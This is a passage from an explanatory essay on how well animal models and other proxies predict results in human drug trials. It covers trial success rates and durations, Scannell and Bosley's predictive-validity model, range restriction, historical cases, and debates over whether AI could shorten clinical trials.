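# Predictive validity of animal models, organoids and other proxies for human trials

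## How medicines are tested and why proxies might replace slow trials

A medicine is worth taking if it helps patients live longer, feel better or function better by enough to outweigh its harms and inconvenience. That balance is its clinical utility, and the only direct way to learn it is to give the medicine to people and track what happens to them. This is slow and expensive, and can be dangerous with an untried substance, so researchers begin with proxies. A proxy is anything they measure in place of the human outcome that matters because it is faster, cheaper or safer to measure. Examples include a mouse with a transplanted tumour, a dish of human liver cells, a cholesterol reading and a computer model of a cell.

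Drug developers have long used proxies to decide which treatments to test in humans. Progress in AI has renewed interest in a more ambitious idea, that highly intelligent systems could use proxies so well, or invent such good ones, that many slow human experiments would become unnecessary. Judging this idea requires some knowledge of how trials work and what makes them slow.

### From the laboratory to approval

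Cariprazine, an antipsychotic that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2015, was developed in the usual way. Chemists at the Hungarian company Gedeon Richter made compounds that bind to the D3 dopamine receptor in the brain, and screened them in the laboratory. Most compounds never get past this stage. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an estimate by EFPIA, the European industry federation, that one or two of every 10,000 substances synthesised in laboratories become medicines.

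Researchers then test the remaining compounds in animals. They look for signs of efficacy in an animal model of the disease and then, as *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine* describes, check safety in several species. Rats are not known to develop schizophrenia, so efficacy tests for schizophrenia drugs rely on substitutes, such as the overactivity that stimulant drugs cause in rats and that known antipsychotics reduce.

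Human trials come in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give rising doses to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase II, they give the drug to patients to choose a dose and look for the first evidence that it works. Phase III tests the drug on a larger scale, often with thousands of patients in several countries, and produces most of the evidence that regulators judge. In cariprazine's main schizophrenia trials, patients took the drug or a placebo for six weeks while clinicians scored their symptoms.

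Most drug candidates are never approved. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. His pass rates imply these outcomes for 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I.

| Stage | Share that pass | Programmes left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
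| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall success rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in a comparable 2014 analysis. The share of programmes passing Phase I fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% by 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies choosing to enrol patients earlier, look for early signs of efficacy and drop weak drugs before they become expensive. But success rates in Phase II and Phase III also fell, which this doesn't explain.

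The figure also depends on what one counts. A drug that fails in one cancer and succeeds in another is one failure and one success in Chancellor's data. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the number of drugs that large companies put into Phase I with the number of new drugs the FDA approved. The average success rate was 14.3%, and individual companies ranged from 8% to 23%.

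By either count, most drugs fail after passing their proxy tests. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) put the clinical failure rate at roughly 80–91% since the 1960s. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning the drug was unsafe, did not work, or did not reach the right place in the body in the right amount. They blame animal testing and recommend human-based laboratory methods. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments, and one works for a company that makes organs-on-chips. Their failure rate agrees with the industry's own numbers, so there is little reason to doubt it. Their case for blaming animal testing based on that rate is weaker, more because of arithmetic than biology.

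### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test screens 1,000 candidate drugs, 10 of which would help patients. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it passes 80% of the good drugs, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it rejects 90% of the bad ones. It passes 8 of the 10 good drugs. It also passes 99 of the 990 bad ones, so 8 of its 107 positive results are correct.

The share of positives that are right is the test's positive predictive value, here about 7.5%. If *p* is the share of candidates that are truly good, then

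positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When good drugs are rare, the second term of the denominator is large because even a small error rate among the many bad drugs produces a lot of false positives. Raising sensitivity to 100% barely helps, since only 10 of 109 positives would be right. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% cuts the false positives to about 10, so that about 8 of 18 positives are right. Nine out of ten drugs in a pipeline can therefore fail even with a proxy that most people would call quite accurate, and a modest-looking improvement in that proxy could greatly increase the share that succeed.

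Developers can also run a second proxy on the drugs that pass the first. If the second test also had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep about 6 of the 8 good drugs and 10 of the 99 bad ones, raising the positive predictive value to 39%. Two mouse models of one disease probably make most of the same errors, so the second would add much less. Proxies also reject some good drugs, which then never enter a trial, so nobody learns that they were good.

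Many proxies give a score instead of a pass or a fail. For these, the more useful measure is predictive validity, which is how closely the scores correlate with clinical utility across many candidate medicines.

### Where the years go

Patients get better or worse for many reasons besides their treatment, so a trial needs a comparison group. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to receive either the drug or a control (a placebo or the standard treatment). The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. Blinding hides the assignment from patients and, where possible, from their doctors, so that hope does not bias the symptoms patients report or the scores doctors give.

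Before the trial starts, the investigators also choose its endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the drug. A clinical endpoint records how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy measured in the trial's patients, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that investigators use instead because they expect it to predict the clinical endpoint.

Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years from the first human study to approval. N-SIDE's *What's the average time to bring a drug to market in 2022?* cites an average of 10.5 years from BIO, an industry group, with 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, and 4.6 for Phase III and the regulator's review combined. Development has not clearly sped up in more recent figures. The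 research company IQVIA put it at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Part of the gap between eight years and ten comes from differing definitions, because measures of a whole programme can include planning, start-up and close-out between trials.

Much of this time goes to enrolling patients and to idle gaps between trials, rather than to waiting for a disease to respond. In the same IQVIA figures, enrollment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Drugs for rare diseases need fewer patients, yet Brown and colleagues found that they take about 1.5 years longer than otherwise similar drugs, perhaps because patients are hard to find and there is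 no agreed endpoint.

Organising trials differently can save some of the time. A platform trial tests several drugs under one protocol with shared infrastructure. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses one such trial in ALS, a fatal disease of the motor nerves, to estimate that a combined Phase II and III test takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence.

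### The argument for replacing trials

The case for letting proxies take over from slow human experiments rests on four premises.

1. Human experiments are slow because they wait for human outcomes.
2. Some cheaper and faster proxy predicts those outcomes.
3. Greater intelligence can find such proxies, or build them.
4. A good enough proxy can replace the slow experiment, and need not merely come before it.

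The premise about waiting already needs qualifying because of enrolment delays and idle gaps. Whether good proxies exist is an empirical question, and the answer varies by disease. AI is relevant to the premise about intelligence.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a prominent version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He accepts that experiments on cells, animals and people run at a fixed speed, but he argues that limits which are strict in the short run become less so later, because intelligence can be used to develop better methods. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. Better animal and cell models, or simulations, might predict human results accurately enough that drugs would need fewer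 rounds of trials. He thinks this matters most for ageing, which unfolds over decades, and he guesses that the most important tool missing from ageing research is a biomarker that stays reliable when people optimise for it.

Amodei also thinks some delay is unavoidable. Researchers cannot deduce everything, so they have to run experiments, look at the results and try again a certain minimum number of times. This is why he expects biology to speed up about tenfold and is very sceptical of a century's progress in one year. He allows roughly a year from start to finish for a single drug that works well.

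In June 2026, Amodei turned the idea into requests to regulators in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, assume that most candidates don't work. He asked the agencies to set standards now for accepting AI methods, so that they could adopt a method as soon as it was shown to work. His list includes models of how a drug moves through the body and acts on it, toxicity predictions that would avoid tests in several animal species, and better choice of doses. It also includes validation of biomarkers in large datasets, "synthetic control arms" that reduce the number of patients a trial must recruit, and new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and degenerative brain disease.

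These proposals combine a weak claim, that better proxies would mean fewer failed trials, with a strong one, that each drug would need fewer trials or none. At Chancellor's rates, companies start about 15 programmes for each one that reaches approval. If better selection doubled the Phase II pass rate to 56% and changed nothing else, they would start between seven and eight. That improvement does not support the strong claim, because a successful programme would still go through every phase and take as long as before. On Amodei's list, toxicity prediction would replace animal tests but not human trials, while dose selection and synthetic controls would reduce the human testing needed. Only a surrogate endpoint removes the wait for a clinical outcome, and researchers must still give patients the drug and measure the surrogate.

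### Better drugs and faster trials

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo argues that the strong claim does not follow from the weak one. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works to make trials quicker and more informative. She was responding to an interview in which Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In her view, he conflated the probability that a drug succeeds with the time it takes to find out. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes about as long for an excellent drug as for a useless one.

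Her best example is osteoporosis. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that after menopause, and the model predicts drug responses well. Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, against about 58% across all diseases, though this may be partly because developers can check whether bone density rises in patients before they commit to Phase III. Even with this unusually good proxy, osteoporosis trials are among the slowest and most expensive in medicine. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Early data on AI also suggest that higher success rates don't necessarily make development faster. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*,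 reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies pass Phase I more often, with no gain in overall speed.

The best reply is that a better drug can have a shorter trial, because a larger effect is easier to measure. Amodei argues in both essays that many trials are large and slow because they test drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life.

The statistics support him. A trial that counts events such as fractures or deaths, with two equal groups and the conventional error rates, needs about 31.4 / (ln *HR*)² events. *HR* is the hazard ratio, the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate without it. The trial needs about 630 events for a drug that cuts the rate by 20% and about 65 for one that halves it. If 1% of untreated people have an event each year, that means some 70,000 person-years of follow-up for the weaker drug and fewer than 9,000 for the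 stronger one.

Some drugs have been approved quickly. Brown and colleagues found that the lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first human trial to approval in 984 days, and the cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor in 1,043. According to Smith, Hart and colleagues in *Accelerating Drug Development*, sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, took about 2.8 years. Amodei's own example is the COVID vaccines, which took nine months.

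Most of these cases also involved factors other than effect size. The FDA approved sotorasib based on a surrogate endpoint, tumour shrinkage, which occurred in about 36% of patients, and its maker still had to run confirmatory trials. Elexacaftor was its company's fourth cystic fibrosis drug, and each of the first three had spent more than 2,000 days in development. The COVID vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of people during a pandemic, so infections accumulated within months.

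A regression by Brown and colleagues also linked accelerated approval, which typically rests on a surrogate, to 3.0 fewer years of development. Breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to drugs with early signs of a substantial improvement, was linked to 1.3 fewer. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that measuring something sooner saves at least as much time as having a better drug. Fast development is rare. Smith and colleagues found that even drugs at the 25th percentile of development time took five to seven years in most fields.

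The reply also fails where outcomes are slow. A trial that needs 9,000 person-years can follow 3,000 people for three years, but it can follow 108,000 people for a month only if the benefit appears within that month. A drug against ageing would presumably need much longer. Rare harms also set a minimum trial size, however large the benefit. To be 95% confident that a side effect strikes fewer than one person in 1,000, investigators must treat about 3,000 people and see no case. Large effects can therefore make a one-year trial feasible for diseases that respond quickly, but for those that respond slowly, the strong claim needs a proxy that regulators would trust in place of the outcome.

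Trials can show researchers why a drug fails, as well as whether it works. *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (Teslo, 2026) gives the example of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back. The first versions killed tumour cells very well in the laboratory but produced no lasting responses in patients. Blood measurements in small trials showed that the engineered cells faded away soon after infusion. After researchers added a second activation signal, the cells multiplied and persisted. In a later Phase II trial, 82% of the treated children and young adults with relapsed or resistant leukaemia went into complete remission, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2017. A perfect laboratory proxy would have made the failed trials unnecessary, but the researchers' laboratory tests had missed the cells' poor persistence, which the trials revealed.

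In at least one area, regulators have begun to accept that a proxy can replace a trial in patients. Biosimilars are near copies of complex biological medicines, and laboratory instruments can now compare copy and original in such detail that a further efficacy trial may add little. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, give this example in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). They contrast it with a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug whose mechanism has never been validated in people, where they think no algorithm's prediction could replace a trial, however high its stated confidence. They propose that regulators state which uncertainty each evidence requirement is meant to resolve, and accept a validated model wherever it can resolve that uncertainty. Little uncertainty remains about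 a biosimilar because the original drug has already been through trials in patients.

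## Measuring how well a proxy predicts results in patients

Before regulators accept a model in place of a trial, they need to know how well its results predict results in patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) expresses this predictive validity as the correlation between a proxy's scores and the results of a later, more definitive test. The correlation is 0 when the scores don't help predict those results and 1 when they predict them perfectly.

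The 2016 paper usually took the next stage of development or the regulator's decision as the definitive test. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), Scannell, Bosley and colleagues used clinical utility instead. They also began to count random measurement error against a proxy, since noise misleads developers whatever its source. By their definition, anything developers use to choose between candidates has a predictive validity, including a chemist's gut feeling and a committee's vote.

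Small differences in a proxy's correlation with utility look unimportant. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a formula for how often a proxy puts two randomly chosen candidates in the right order, assuming scores and utility are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.5, the proxy is right two times out of three. A correlation of 0.6 raises that to about 70%, and few biologists would give up a cheap, fast test for that improvement.

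Scannell and Bosley's main result is that developers should often choose a more predictive proxy over one that lets them test more candidates. Their model assumes that developers could make many candidates, of which fewer than about one in ten would do well enough in patients. Developers score the candidates with proxies that correlate to varying degrees with clinical utility and with one another, and advance those that score above some threshold. Because the model assumes good candidates are rare, it describes laboratory and animal testing better than late-stage trials.

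Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and that developers advance only the top-scoring one in 10,000. Scannell and colleagues calculate that raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the chosen candidate is good, from 5% to 10%. At a correlation of 0.4, developers would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to reach 10%. Across much of the range the two papers explore, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many. For a typical large company, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would add nearly as much value as doubling the profit on every drug the company launched.

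### Working through the normal model

A simplified version of the model shows where this result comes from. Let *S* be a candidate's score and *U* its clinical utility, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is *ρ* and their joint distribution is normal, then

*U* = *ρS* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *ε*,

where *ε* is everything about the candidate's utility that the score misses. It has a mean of 0 and is unrelated to the score. When developers test *N* candidates and pick the top scorer, *ε* therefore averages out to nothing, and

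expected utility of the top scorer = *ρ* × *M*(*N*),

where *M*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a normal distribution. It is 3.24 for 1,000 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴, agrees with these to within about 0.01. Multiplying by the correlation gives the expected utility of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

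| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 3.65 |

Testing 1,000 candidates with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.6 with results in patients works as well as testing 10,000 with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.75, testing 1,000 candidates works as well as testing a million at 0.5.

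The reason is that *M*(*N*) grows very slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln *N*). Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds 0.61, and each of the next two tenfold increases adds about 0.5. Multiplying by the correlation shrinks these gains. With a correlation of 0.2, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the winner's expected utility by only 0.32, compared with 1.2 at a correlation of 0.75. Large screens are therefore most useful to people who already have a good proxy. Scannell similarly told Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that quality beats quantity, but having both is best.

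How many extra candidates a better proxy is worth depends on what developers want. With 10,000 candidates, raising predictive validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the selected candidate's average utility as much as screening nearly 80 times as many candidates would. Scannell and colleagues put the figure at 40 times because they count only candidates whose utility exceeds a high threshold. With a weaker proxy, the selected candidate's utility depends more on chance, which sometimes puts it above the threshold.

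The candidate that scores highest on the proxy is also unlikely to be the best in the pool. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show that with just under 200 candidates, the correlation must be about 0.92 for a 50% chance that the same candidate ranks first on both measures. As the number of candidates, *N*, grows, this probability falls towards 1/*N*, even though the top scorer's expected utility keeps rising. This matters little in practice because developers need a good drug, not necessarily the best one.

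### Searching harder with the same proxy

An AI system that designs molecules and scores them on a computer can greatly increase *N* without changing *ρ*. In the normal model, this always helps, with diminishing returns, but it also makes the top scores more misleading. With a correlation of 0.5, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 and an expected utility of 1.62. For the top-scoring of a million, the figures are 4.86 and 2.43. The expected utility is higher, but the gap between expected score and expected utility has grown by half.

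This depends on the errors being normally distributed. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and found results that were often similar but "sometimes predictably different". A proxy is dangerous when its errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose a screen measures how well compounds kill bacteria in a dish, again with a correlation of 0.5. One compound in 10,000 is a general poison, like bleach, which kills bacteria better than any real antibiotic. Suppose also that poisons are as useful to patients as the average compound, although in reality they would probably be worse. If the screen includes a poison, a poison will score highest. The chance of this is about 10% with 1,000 compounds, 63% with 10,000 and more than 99.99% with 100,000. The top scorer's expected utility falls from 1.47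 to 0.71 and then to almost nothing, so beyond a certain point, screening more compounds finds worse drugs on average.

If each of the poisons scored ten standard deviations above the average compound, the correlation would fall only from 0.5 to just under 0.498. Two proxies can therefore have almost the same predictive validity, and one of them can still fail completely when a powerful search selects the compounds with the highest scores. Errors that follow a power law have the same effect more gradually, provided that they are unrelated to utility and that utility has thinner tails.

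Chemists who know to look for a general poison can catch it by also testing compounds on human cells, but errors that nobody has anticipated are harder to catch. Scannell described one to Lubroth from the early days of designing drugs against single proteins. Chemists first optimised compounds for potency against the protein, and the compounds were so bad in other respects that nobody could rescue them once more realistic tests exposed the problems. Amodei wants an ageing biomarker that stays reliable when people optimise for it, which would have to be free of such errors. A high correlation among ordinary treatments would not show that a biomarker was free of them.

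### Why validity is so rarely measured

To measure a proxy's validity directly, researchers would have to give patients a representative sample of candidate drugs, including many that scored badly on the proxy. The US Army Air Forces did something similar with its pilot selection tests during the Second World War, admitting about 1,000 applicants to training regardless of their scores. Drug developers can't do the same with compounds that looked useless or toxic in animals, so patients receive only the candidates that passed.

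A proxy seems worse than it is when we look only at the candidates that passed selection. Dunbar and Linn (1991) worked out this effect for aptitude tests in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*. In their example, recruiters select people using a test that has a true correlation of 0.50 with job performance. A second test, not used for selection, has a true correlation of 0.45.

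| People selected | Observed correlation of the test used to select | Observed correlation of the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Top half | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Top 5% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The selected people all have similar scores on the first test, so the small differences that remain between them predict little. Drug developers select much more harshly than this. A standard formula, which RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* sets out, links the observed correlation *r* to the correlation *R* in the whole population:

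*R* = *r*(*S*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*S*²/*s*²).

Here *S* and *s* are the standard deviations of the scores before and after selection. If developers advance only the top candidate in 1,000, a proxy with a true correlation of 0.5 will show a correlation of about 0.15 among the drugs that reach patients. Animal tests can therefore remove most of the bad drugs even if their scores barely predict which of the remaining drugs succeed in trials, so a weak correlation among those drugs doesn't show that the tests were useless.

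Selection also distorts comparisons between proxies. In Dunbar and Linn's example, the worse of two tests looks better once recruiters reject about 40% of applicants. Comparing a new laboratory method with mice gives the new method the same unfair advantage if the drugs used in the comparison reached trials because they did well in mice.

The formula can in principle correct for the effect of selection, but it assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter, and the analyst must know what the selection was based on. When Dunbar and Linn applied it to simulated data in which a closely related hidden variable had determined the selection, it gave a correlation of 0.54 instead of the true 0.60. Companies choose drugs based on many test results, as well as budgets and commercial hopes, so a corrected correlation for a drug proxy would probably also be too low.

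Given these obstacles, Scannell and colleagues recommend structured guessing. Experts would separately rate how well a model reproduces the biology of the disease, whether its doses and outcomes match those of the planned trial, how carefully researchers run the experiments, and for which patients and drugs the results should hold. They would then estimate the correlation between the model's results and results in patients, with a range, such as 0.7 with a 90% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8. For a disease the criteria don't yet cover, such as Alzheimer's, a specialist would need several weeks to adapt them and another week or two to assess each rodent model. This is little work by the standards of drug development, but companies seldom seem to do it. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers for drugs entering Phase I. Fewer than a third included any attempt to justify the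 choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

Analysts usually value drugs by multiplying historical pass rates for each phase as though the phases were independent, so their estimates don't account for the quality of a company's decisions. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) consider two companies that are identical except that one has better tools for deciding which drugs to advance. Their approach, as Scannell explained it to Lubroth, splits each pass rate into the good drugs that pass and the bad drugs that pass by mistake. A better early test then changes the mix of good and bad drugs at every later stage, and the analyst can calculate what the test is worth.

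### Antibacterials, hepatitis C and stomach acid

Hardly anyone has measured predictive validity, so Scannell tests the theory against history. Most of the accounts below come from him and his co-authors, and he has sold consulting services to companies that market disease models.

His favourite example is antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, the German researcher Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on bacterial cultures and infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice. Tests on cultures alone would have missed it, because it had no effect on bacteria until the body converted it into the active drug. Further work on the dye led to Prontosil, which doctors used against streptococcal infections.

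By 1995, companies had switched to high-throughput screening, testing huge libraries of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds each. It got five leads but no broad-spectrum drug (one that works against many kinds of bacteria) worth taking into trials. In total, 34 companies ran more than 125 antibacterial screens without producing a credible candidate.

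Scannell and colleagues show that one would expect this if Domagk's methods had a validity of 0.8 and the modern screens 0.2, correlations they chose to illustrate the point. In the simplified model above, the best of 200 compounds would then have an expected utility of 2.2, and the best of ten million only 1.1. If Domagk's methods had a validity of 0.8, modern screens with a validity above roughly 0.4 should have done better.

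There are good biological reasons to think the screens were that poor. Bacteria have barriers that keep compounds out and pumps that expel them, and a test on an isolated protein includes neither. Some of the proteins may have been essential to bacteria in a dish but not in a patient. The main rival explanations are that the 1990s libraries contained few compounds suited to killing bacteria, and that broad-spectrum drugs are harder to find than a narrow one like Prontosil. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had even fewer compounds to choose from, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with methods like his. This weakens both explanations, but those companies may have found the easiest compounds first.

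Hepatitis C is a cleaner case because the disease stayed the same while the model changed. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells. Cultures produced so little virus that researchers often could not tell new viral RNA from the RNA they had added, so drug tests would have been mostly noise. A decade later, Lohmann and colleagues created the replicon, a shortened viral genome that copies itself reliably inside cultured liver cancer cells. It lacks the genes for the virus's outer structure but keeps the copying machinery, and researchers can add a gene that makes cells carrying it glow.

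Replicons helped researchers discover most of the first classes of drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus, and improve all of them before trials. These drugs, which include sofosbuvir, replaced a poorly tolerated and often ineffective treatment with a quick cure. The replicon was less lifelike than a whole virus in a cell, but it consistently reproduced the part of the biology that the drugs target. It also worked in high-throughput screens, which supports Scannell's view that screening more compounds helps once the model predicts well. One before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the success was due to the replicon, though it is hard to see how researchers could have developed the drugs without something like it.

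Live animals were a good model for stomach acid. Scannell told Lubroth what he remembered hearing from Brian Warrington, a chemist who worked with James Black in the early 1970s on the first H2 antagonists, a class of drugs that reduce stomach acid. By this account, the team improved some of its compounds by testing them in animals, where it could measure acid production, the drug's passage through the body and its side effects at the same time. Each round of testing was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it kept the chemists from perfecting one property at the expense of the others.

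Proton pump inhibitors, a later class of drugs that also reduce stomach acid, succeeded every time companies developed one for duodenal ulcers, according to an analysis by Shih and colleagues that Scannell and colleagues cite. That record overstates how good the animal models were, because once the first drug in the class had worked in patients, developers of the others had human evidence to guide them.

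### Do good models put themselves out of work?

Scannell argues that the best models fall out of use because they succeed. A good model leads to good drugs, which in time become cheap generics. A new drug would have to beat them, so companies lose interest in the disease and stop using the model. A poor model leads to few good drugs, so the disease remains untreated and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better. The average validity of the models in use then falls, even if nobody replaces a good model with a worse one.

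He gives cancer research as an example of a field that kept using poor models. The US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two fast-growing mouse leukaemias from 1955 and moved to 60 human cancer cell lines in 1985. Drugs found with such models cured some childhood leukaemias and testicular cancers, which also grow fast or die easily when a drug damages their DNA. The drugs did much less for most advanced cancers. Fast-growing cell lines remained standard even though trial failure rates stayed very high.

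The rat model of osteoporosis predicts well, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development, which fits the pattern. Teslo attributes the small number of candidates to the size and cost of fracture trials, but both explanations could be true. Antibacterials do not fit the pattern. Bacteria evolve resistance, so the world still needs new antibiotics, but companies dropped a productive method because another was faster and looked more scientific. Scannell treats this as a separate problem, in which managers trade validity, which they can't measure, for measurable throughput.

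A more basic difficulty is telling whether some diseases remain uncured because their models are poor. Complicated biology may make a disease hard both to model and to treat, in which case better models might not have helped much. Without measurements of validity over time, the claim that poor models hold back cures is a plausible hypothesis that fits several cases.

### Explaining the fall in productivity

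Scannell and Bosley proposed their theory to explain why inflation-adjusted research spending per approved drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, chemistry, screening and DNA sequencing became hundreds to billions of times more efficient. Scannell calls the rise in spending per drug Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips). He told Lubroth that productivity has been roughly flat since 2010.

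Failed trials caused by falling validity can't explain all of the rise in the cost of an approval. The 2014 analysis that Chancellor used for comparison put the success rate at 10.4%, or about ten programmes for each approval. Even if every programme had succeeded in 1950, a rise in failures could have increased the cost only about tenfold. The failure rates that Filipova and colleagues cite suggest that the actual effect since the 1960s was closer to twofold. The rest of the increase must come from spending more on each candidate. Falling validity might explain why much better tools did not raise the success rate. Developers had far more compounds to choose from and should have been choosing better ones, unless the tests they used to choose were getting worse.

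Scannell names three other causes. One, which he calls the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that new drugs must beat a growing stock of cheap old ones. This would make proxies look worse even if they had not changed. In the normal model, if the correlation is 0.5 and developers advance the top candidate in 10,000, that candidate has about a one in three chance of meeting a standard that 1% of all candidates meet. If the standard rises so that only 0.1% meet it, the chance falls to about one in ten.

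Another cause is caution among regulators, who have demanded more evidence since the US tightened its law in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. This has raised the cost of trials. Caution may also have reduced validity. In the 1950s, doctors discovered the first antipsychotics and antidepressants by trying compounds on patients early and watching what happened. They tested few compounds, but tests in humans predict human responses better than tests in any animal. Scannell adds that few people would want to return to the way researchers treated patients then. The remaining cause is that profitable companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff.

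A more common explanation is that earlier researchers already made the easy discoveries. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely define "easy," underestimate how hard the old discoveries were, and tend to judge how hard a discovery is by how much it costs to make. Their own theory is arguably a version of the same idea, in which the easy discoveries were in diseases with good models. Its advantage is that it suggests a remedy, which is to build better models.

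They saw early support in the rise in drug approvals from about 2012. They attributed the rise to drugs for cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where laboratory models match patients unusually well. Other things also changed in those fields. For example, high drug prices drew a lot of money into cancer research, and Scannell suspects that the large number of similar drug candidates that resulted has raised failure rates.

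Scannell thinks companies don't invest more in better models because the inventor of a model captures little of its value. Cancer researchers told him that they knew their models were poor, but that as soon as a company published early trial results, rivals would learn which target its better model had identified. The rivals could then make their own drugs against that target without having paid for the model. A patent protects a new molecule much better, even when there is little evidence that the molecule will help anyone. AI doesn't remove the incentive to invest in molecules rather than models, and Scannell says that some AI companies have chosen biological models because they are easy to automate. Training on data from a poor model, he told Lubroth, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data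 and use AI to get more out of it.

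## How often animal and human results agree

Because researchers rarely measure predictive validity, arguments about animal models usually rest on three simpler kinds of figures: the share of animal-tested treatments that regulators later approve, how often animal studies find a benefit compared with human studies, and how accurately animal safety tests predict harm in people. People often quote one of these as if it were another, although a model can do well on one and badly on the others.

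### Five per cent and 86 per cent

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, pooled 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases, including drugs, surgery and diets. Their main figures cover the 281 treatments first studied in animals at least ten years earlier. Of these, 50% reached a human study of some kind, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won approval. For treatments that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to a human study, 7 years to a randomised trial and 10 years to approval.

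If half the treatments entered human studies and 5% won approval, about one in ten of those that entered succeeded. That is close to the industry success rates of 6.7% and 10.4% that Chancellor reported for drugs entering Phase I. So the 5% largely reflects the usual rate of failure in clinical trials, calculated from a total that includes treatments that never entered human studies.

The figure also depends heavily on which diseases the reviews covered. Diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, accounted for 166 of the 281 treatments, and only 1% of those won approval. Without them, the approval rate would be about 11%. The definition of success matters too. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 83 drugs that had gone from rodent studies of acute injury into human trials. Three clearly succeeded for the injury researchers had tested in rodents, but another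 29 had approval for a different use.

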